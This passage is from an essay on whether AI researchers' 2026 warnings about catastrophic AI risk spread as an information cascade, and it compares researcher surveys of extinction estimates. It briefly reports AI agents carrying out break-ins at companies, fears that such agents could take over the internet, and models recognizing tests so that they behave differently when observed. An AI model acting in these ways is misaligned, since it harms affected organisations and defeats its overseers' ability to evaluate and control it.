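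The count also leaves out people who didn't sign. Mowshowitz cites Andrew Trask's estimate that about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The others may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen the statement, and many of them probably don't do research. Signing was presumably easiest at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. OpenAI also endorsed the statement, and Altman said the company had helped shape its wording.

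### Reasons, numbers and old opinions

In a cascade, what people say doesn't depend on their own evidence, but several of these speakers described theirs. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating what AI can do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been a shock. Geoff Penington of OpenAI had once wished that big improvements in training were easier to find, but now half wished they were harder.

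The *Personal Statement* gives the fullest account of a change of mind. Its author had expected language models to end up like earlier AI methods, as useful tools with obvious limits, and still thinks the critics are right that models need far too much data to learn. But researchers can now use models in many new ways to build better ones, and the agents in the recent break-ins behaved in ways nobody would have predicted, even knowing what mistakes their developers had made. The author also disagrees with the earlier speakers, arguing that models are becoming so good at recognizing tests that experiments will soon reveal almost nothing about how they would behave unobserved. If that is right, extra time for safety research is worth less than Amodei hopes. Someone merely following the others would have had little reason to say this.

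Stating exact probabilities prevents a cascade in the basic model, but Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is too vague to prevent one. Readers also can't tell from it what Hubinger would have thought without hearing colleagues' opinions.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence from inside the companies, and VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". People who give reasons for a view didn't necessarily reach it independently, since they can pass on reasons they heard from each other.

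Some speakers had expressed these fears long before Coxon did, which is the best evidence that Coxon didn't create them. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI risk, in which Amodei took part before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei mentions working on the problem in 2016. Fortune (2026) counts at least four similar warnings since 2023 from people more senior than Coxon.

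However, long-held opinions can also come from other people. The 2013 debate included Eliezer Yudkowsky and others already concerned about AI safety, so members of a small community could have persuaded each other long before the public heard of them. Amodei's early statements rule out a cascade that began in September 2026, but not one that began before 2013.

Amodei's opinion about slowing down is fairly new, unlike his concern about the risk. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from existing models if they had another year or two.

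### A shared shock

News of the break-in at Hugging Face reached AI researchers everywhere at about the same time, giving them shared evidence, like the trial that persuaded ten doctors to adopt a drug. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, reports widespread alarm inside and outside AI companies. Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

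Amodei says he changed his mind because of the incident and because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly could take over the whole internet. Someone who thinks better security would have stopped the agents will find the incident less alarming. People can read METR's report and judge for themselves, whereas in a cascade they can't see each other's private signals. If the break-in explains most of the alarm, the agreement of a thousand researchers is mainly evidence of how experts interpret one event.

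The shock of the break-in would explain warnings in July better than warnings in September. Hubinger and Marks had known about it for seven weeks when they replied to Coxon, so it can't explain why they spoke that evening. It also can't explain why Anthropic called in June for a way to pause.

Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that earlier warnings didn't spread because the public was less receptive, and that the break-in and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had changed this by September. That may explain why so many people besides researchers listened to Coxon, whose post had 169 million views by September 13, according to paddo. The view count reflects public interest, but it is very little evidence of what researchers believed.

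### Private fear made public

Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but added, "I hear the same people express fear privately." VandeHei and Allen had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and said those people sounded increasingly "spooked". If these accounts are right, the researchers resembled the engineers who all thought their plant was unsafe but waited for colleagues to speak first.

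John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing the July statement. He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for companies to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately favors coordination may see no point in saying so if they don't know whether people at rival companies agree. More than a thousand signatures from people at competing companies can remove that doubt without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

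Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, became more optimistic about how people will handle AI, largely because of the statement. That seems reasonable, since the signatures are direct evidence that people in the industry would support coordination, though they are much weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is.

The fear was never well hidden, though. Amodei had written about the risks for years, and Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to a result from a 2022 survey of researchers. Coxon describes people toning down what they believe, which is milder than the preference falsification that Kuran studied. The replies to Coxon may have revealed more about how openly senior staff were now willing to express the fear than about whether it existed.

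### Commercial motive

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Skeptics suspect that the companies warn about their products to advertise how powerful the products are, or to invite regulation that only the largest companies could satisfy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

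Alexander calls the stories about a corporate plot "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that people such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left their companies to speak. He adds that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the plot would be an "incredibly dumb" business strategy. Coxon fits Alexander's account because he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares.

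This is strong evidence that the main speakers mean what they say, especially the record from 2013, when Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. It is weaker evidence that commercial interests had no influence on the remedies they propose. Amodei writes in his essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a leading company has more reason to like that idea than one trying to catch up. So Karpf's question about who should set the pace is still a good one, even if every warning is sincere.

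Alexander's reply also doesn't settle whether there was a cascade. People in a cascade are sincere, and experts outside the companies can be influenced by the same colleagues and arguments as those inside.

### Speaking and believing

The willingness to speak, the belief itself, or both could have spread from one researcher to the next. The record supports a small cascade in speaking. Hubinger and Marks spoke because Coxon had, and the July statement had already shown that many colleagues would sign a milder warning. This fits Granovetter's threshold model, in which people act once enough others have, but it is not necessarily an information cascade, because the belief itself may not have spread.

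There is little sign of a cascade in belief. Hubinger and Marks wrote as though confirming views they already held, while Amodei and the OpenAI researcher attributed their changes of mind to events and to what models can now do. Marks's remark that senior staff worry more is also slight evidence against deference, since juniors who had simply adopted their seniors' opinion should be about equally worried. Most likely, many of these researchers were already afraid, the summer's events made them more so, and Coxon's post prompted some to say it. Much less is known about the hundreds of signers who left no comment, some of whom may well have deferred to better-known colleagues.

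Telling the explanations apart would require records of what researchers privately believed on particular dates. Suppose a researcher said publicly in mid-September that there was a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The invented figures below show the different history of private estimates that each explanation implies.

| Explanation | July 20, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in | September 7, before Coxon's post | September 15 |
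|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade in belief after Coxon's post | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Shared shock | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Private fear made public | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Commercial motive | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Real histories would be harder to interpret. A rise between July and September could be a response to the break-in or to worried colleagues, so researchers would also have to say what their own evidence suggested, leaving aside other people's opinions. An estimate that stayed at 10 percent could result from a much older cascade. The estimates would have to cover the same outcome over the same period, unlike those of Coxon, Hubinger and Marks, and come from people who never spoke in public as well as those who did. An AI company that had been asking its researchers for anonymous estimates every month or two would already have most of these data.

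## Dismissal of AI risk, and what surveys of AI researchers show

Herding can lead people to dismiss a danger as easily as to fear it. Leading AI researchers publicly ridiculed fears of dangerous AI in 2015 and 2016, and skeptics also rejected the 2026 warnings. Both groups may have been relying on their own evidence, following respected colleagues, or wary of sounding alarmed.

### Ridicule in 2015 and 2016

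In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The next year Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American AI society when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5 percent said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni's article on the survey ran under a headline stating that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

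Ng and the fellows were mostly making a judgment about timing. They had good evidence of their own, because they worked with systems that failed at simple tasks, so they could have reached the same view without copying anyone. But a distant danger can still be real, and Etzioni hadn't asked whether superintelligence would be dangerous once it arrived.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, when some people feared superintelligent AI and others considered it science fiction. On average, the experts put the chance that superintelligent AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Some of them came from conferences on closely related subjects, so they probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did.

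In 2016 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It asked them to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and to estimate the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the median answer as 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more.

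The median was 5 percent, but it should have been close to zero if the ridicule had led most researchers to believe privately that the danger was absurd. Nor does a median of 5 percent mean that most were secretly terrified. A researcher who saw a one in twenty chance of disaster several decades away might not have thought it worth mentioning.

Researchers also had their reputations to consider when deciding whether to speak up. An academic AI researcher explains in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the field had gone through "AI winters", when its reputation suffered because researchers had promised too much. Academics then learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. A warning about superintelligence sounds much like another inflated promise, since both assume that AI will become very powerful. Researchers risked looking unserious if they voiced such a warning but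 risked little by laughing at it.

Some of the embarrassment lasted. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a scientist at a leading AI company who defended the word "singularity" in an anonymous interview, "though it is mocked". The scientist used it to mean the point beyond which nobody can foresee what self-improving AI will do.

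The dismissal of AI risk in 2015 and 2016 therefore seems to have come more from a sincere belief that the danger was far off, combined with a professional distaste for speculation, than from an information cascade. That distaste would have discouraged warnings even if Ng had never compared fearing killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

### The skeptics of 2026

Sharp (2026), a technology commentator who doesn't do AI research, wrote one of the harshest replies to the September warnings. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp wrote that "some people are just crazy" and described the AI industry as an echo chamber. Sharp argued that killing billions of people with a bioweapon would be extremely difficult, that launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and that banks keep backups offline. Sharp recalled that in 2019 Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI had thought GPT-2, an early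 language model, too dangerous to release.

A writer who gives checkable reasons and tells readers not to defer to AI researchers isn't obviously following the crowd. But Sharp's evidence comes from other people's articles and posts, so many columns like this could rest on the same few sources. The GPT-2 episode is a fair reason to give Amodei's warnings less weight, but it is weak evidence about the far more capable agents that broke into companies in 2026. The disagreement is also narrower than Sharp's tone suggests. Sharp expects self-improving AI to exist soon, if it doesn't already, but doubts that it will have harmful aims or that people would be unable to stop it.

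In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who spent years building and researching AI, looks for the ideology behind the warnings. An insider is well placed to notice whether colleagues absorb beliefs from each other, so Kohout's account gives some support to the idea that alarm about AI spread through a cascade. It doesn't show that the alarm is mistaken, since people can absorb true beliefs from colleagues too.

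Academic researchers remain somewhat more cautious about speculation, according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, but it is now very hard to find a task they would say AI surely can't do anytime soon. This shift helps test why researchers had dismissed AI risk. Those who did so because powerful AI seemed far away should change their estimates as AI improves, while those who were protecting their reputations should wait for colleagues to move first. Academics' changed expectations suggest that many of them had been responding to evidence, at least about timing.

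People can expect powerful AI without fearing it. The same paper describes researchers who think AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". They may think the danger is small, or that they can do nothing about it.

Experts may now face social pressure against both dismissing AI risk and warning about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that people in the debate had begun calling each other "doomer" and "accelerationist". An employee may hesitate to call a warning nonsense if their chief executive has signed it, and an academic with skeptical colleagues may hesitate to endorse it. Public statements don't show how many people on either side are holding back.

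### What private answers add

People who make public statements have chosen to speak, so their views can be very unusual. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine experts who warned that AI could soon kill everyone. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two especially high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

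A journalist could easily have found nine worried experts well before September. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Even the lower figure corresponds to about a thousand people in the sample. A journalist looking for the opposite view could have started with Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, who according to Field believes the probability is effectively zero.

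A private survey is better evidence of what researchers believe because it includes people who would never post about the subject. Respondents can't see each other's answers, and they have less to gain by pleasing an employer or impressing colleagues. They also all answer the same question, whereas Irving gave no time limit and Williams's estimate covered three years.

Surveys can still attract unrepresentative respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50 percent for the risk, on a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. The median among AI researchers was 5 percent. To avoid this problem, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published in six major AI conferences and journals, paid participants, and described the topic only as "the future of AI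 progress". About 15 percent responded.

Some researchers refused on principle to take the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many questions took an "existential-risk perspective". Some of the questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not all researchers accept. That objection is fair for those questions, but the 5 percent also came from a question without that assumption, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

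Refusals like Dietterich's probably didn't change the median much. A tiny informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that such objections might explain 10 percent of non-responses, or about 1,700 people. If all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents, the median for all 20,000 people would be the survey's 45th percentile, which was still 5 percent.

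The figure is also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result, but it is also a reason to doubt that the answers were independent. Someone who has barely thought about a subject has little evidence of their own, so their estimate probably reflects what they have heard from others, or the habit of saying "5 percent" for anything unlikely but possible.

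A survey prevents people from copying each other's answers, but it can't undo earlier influence on their beliefs. For example, every doctor in a cascade of adoptions would say, even in private, that the drug probably worked.

Researchers' probabilities are rough as well. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI, the median was 10 percent. For extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, it was 5 percent. The first outcome is part of the second, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly mattered. AI Impacts also cites an experiment in which a group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that the 5 percent answers are unlikely to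 be clumsy attempts to express a tiny number, because so many researchers gave 10 percent or more. That is a persuasive argument that researchers didn't mean one in a million, but they could still have said 1 or 2 percent on another day.

### Why the surveys seem to disagree

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Larger shares named malicious use (11 percent), misinformation (9 percent), jobs (7 percent) and hype about AI (5 percent). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the work sorting the answers, called the result a "clear corrective" to media coverage of extinction.

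This result can be consistent with AI Impacts' because the two teams asked different questions. Suppose a hundred researchers all think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity. Three of them worry about that most, while the other ninety-seven worry more about criminals, who are already misusing AI. AI Impacts would report a median risk of 10 percent, and the other team would report that 3 percent of researchers worry most about extinction. If extinction were everyone's second greatest worry, the other team's figure would be zero.

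Karanam acknowledges that the 3 percent figure is incomplete, and it also depends on how the team grouped the answers. The team put alignment and control in a separate category, with 4 percent. Adding the categories for advanced AI, safety and disempowerment brings the total to at most 12 percent, and some of those respondents probably had milder problems in mind.

Some of the conflict remains, because a 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation. Researchers who give that probability but worry more about misinformation may think extinction is too distant to plan for, or they may not take their own number very seriously. The London survey is therefore a reason to doubt how firmly researchers believe the probabilities they give, though it doesn't show that the probabilities are wrong.

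Field asked 111 experts about both kinds of statement. 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least roughly one in five must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that other people exaggerate it. A journalist could use the same survey to report that experts are worried or that many of them think the worry is overblown.

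| Who asked | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% (10% in one version) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June and July 2024 | 4,260 authors of online AI papers | The "one thing" that worries you most | 3% existential risk, 4% alignment and control |
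| Field | By January 2025 | 111 experts, mostly academics | Agreement with statements about AI risk | 77% say researchers should be concerned, 43% say the risks are overstated |
| Field and colleagues | August and September 2025 | 25 researchers | Interviews about AI that automates AI research | 20 of 25 named it among the most severe and urgent risks |

O'Donovan and colleagues also surveyed a different group, which included people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. They received 4,260 usable responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 percent.

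The 25 interviews are the least suitable for estimating what researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looking for those who worked at leading AI companies or had written about AI that improves itself. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and other participants' recommendations, so some participants may have influenced each other, though the researchers also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. The interviews are more useful for showing where researchers differ. Academics were more skeptical than company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively. The two groups may have been following different colleagues, but company researchers also see unreleased models and have a financial interest in believing that their work will change the world.

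Much of the disagreement is over whether very powerful AI is coming. In the London survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 percent versus 1 percent) and less likely to worry most about hype (2 percent versus 10 percent).

Field found that the least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. A cascade of dismissal would be most likely among the experts who knew least, but they may also have avoided the subject because they already had good reasons to think it unimportant. The most worried experts could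 have been influenced too, since people who learn the concepts from the same small literature may also pick up their fears from it.

### Answers from before the warnings

All four sets of answers in the table, and those of another 1,580 researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2024, predate the warnings of July and September 2026. Many researchers already thought there was a substantial probability that AI would destroy humanity, so the 2026 warnings can't have created that belief. People other than company employees in San Francisco held it too. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent in both industry and academia, and among people who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia. Sharp's echo chamber doesn't explain these medians, though it might help to explain estimates of 50 or 70 percent.

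In May 2023, during an earlier wave of public alarm, many prominent AI scientists signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later, AI Impacts repeated three questions from its 2022 survey about outcomes as bad as extinction, and the median answers had not changed. This is evidence against a large cascade in private beliefs after the statement, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed. So many people answer in round numbers that the median can stay at 5 percent even when quite a few of them change their minds.

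The old surveys are weaker evidence about dismissal in 2026 because many respondents doubted that the methods of the time would lead to very powerful AI. Only 27 percent of Field's experts thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, though the two groups may overlap. Someone who held those views in 2024 could have had sound reasons and still have changed their mind since. Skeptics therefore can't use the London survey's 3 percent to show that researchers were calm after the break-ins, and worried researchers can't use the older surveys to show that their colleagues had come to agree with them.

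In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Even if they answered after the September warnings, the warnings may not have changed many minds, because in Field's much smaller survey, 42 percent had already said that people should build AGI "eventually, but not soon", and another 7 percent had said never.
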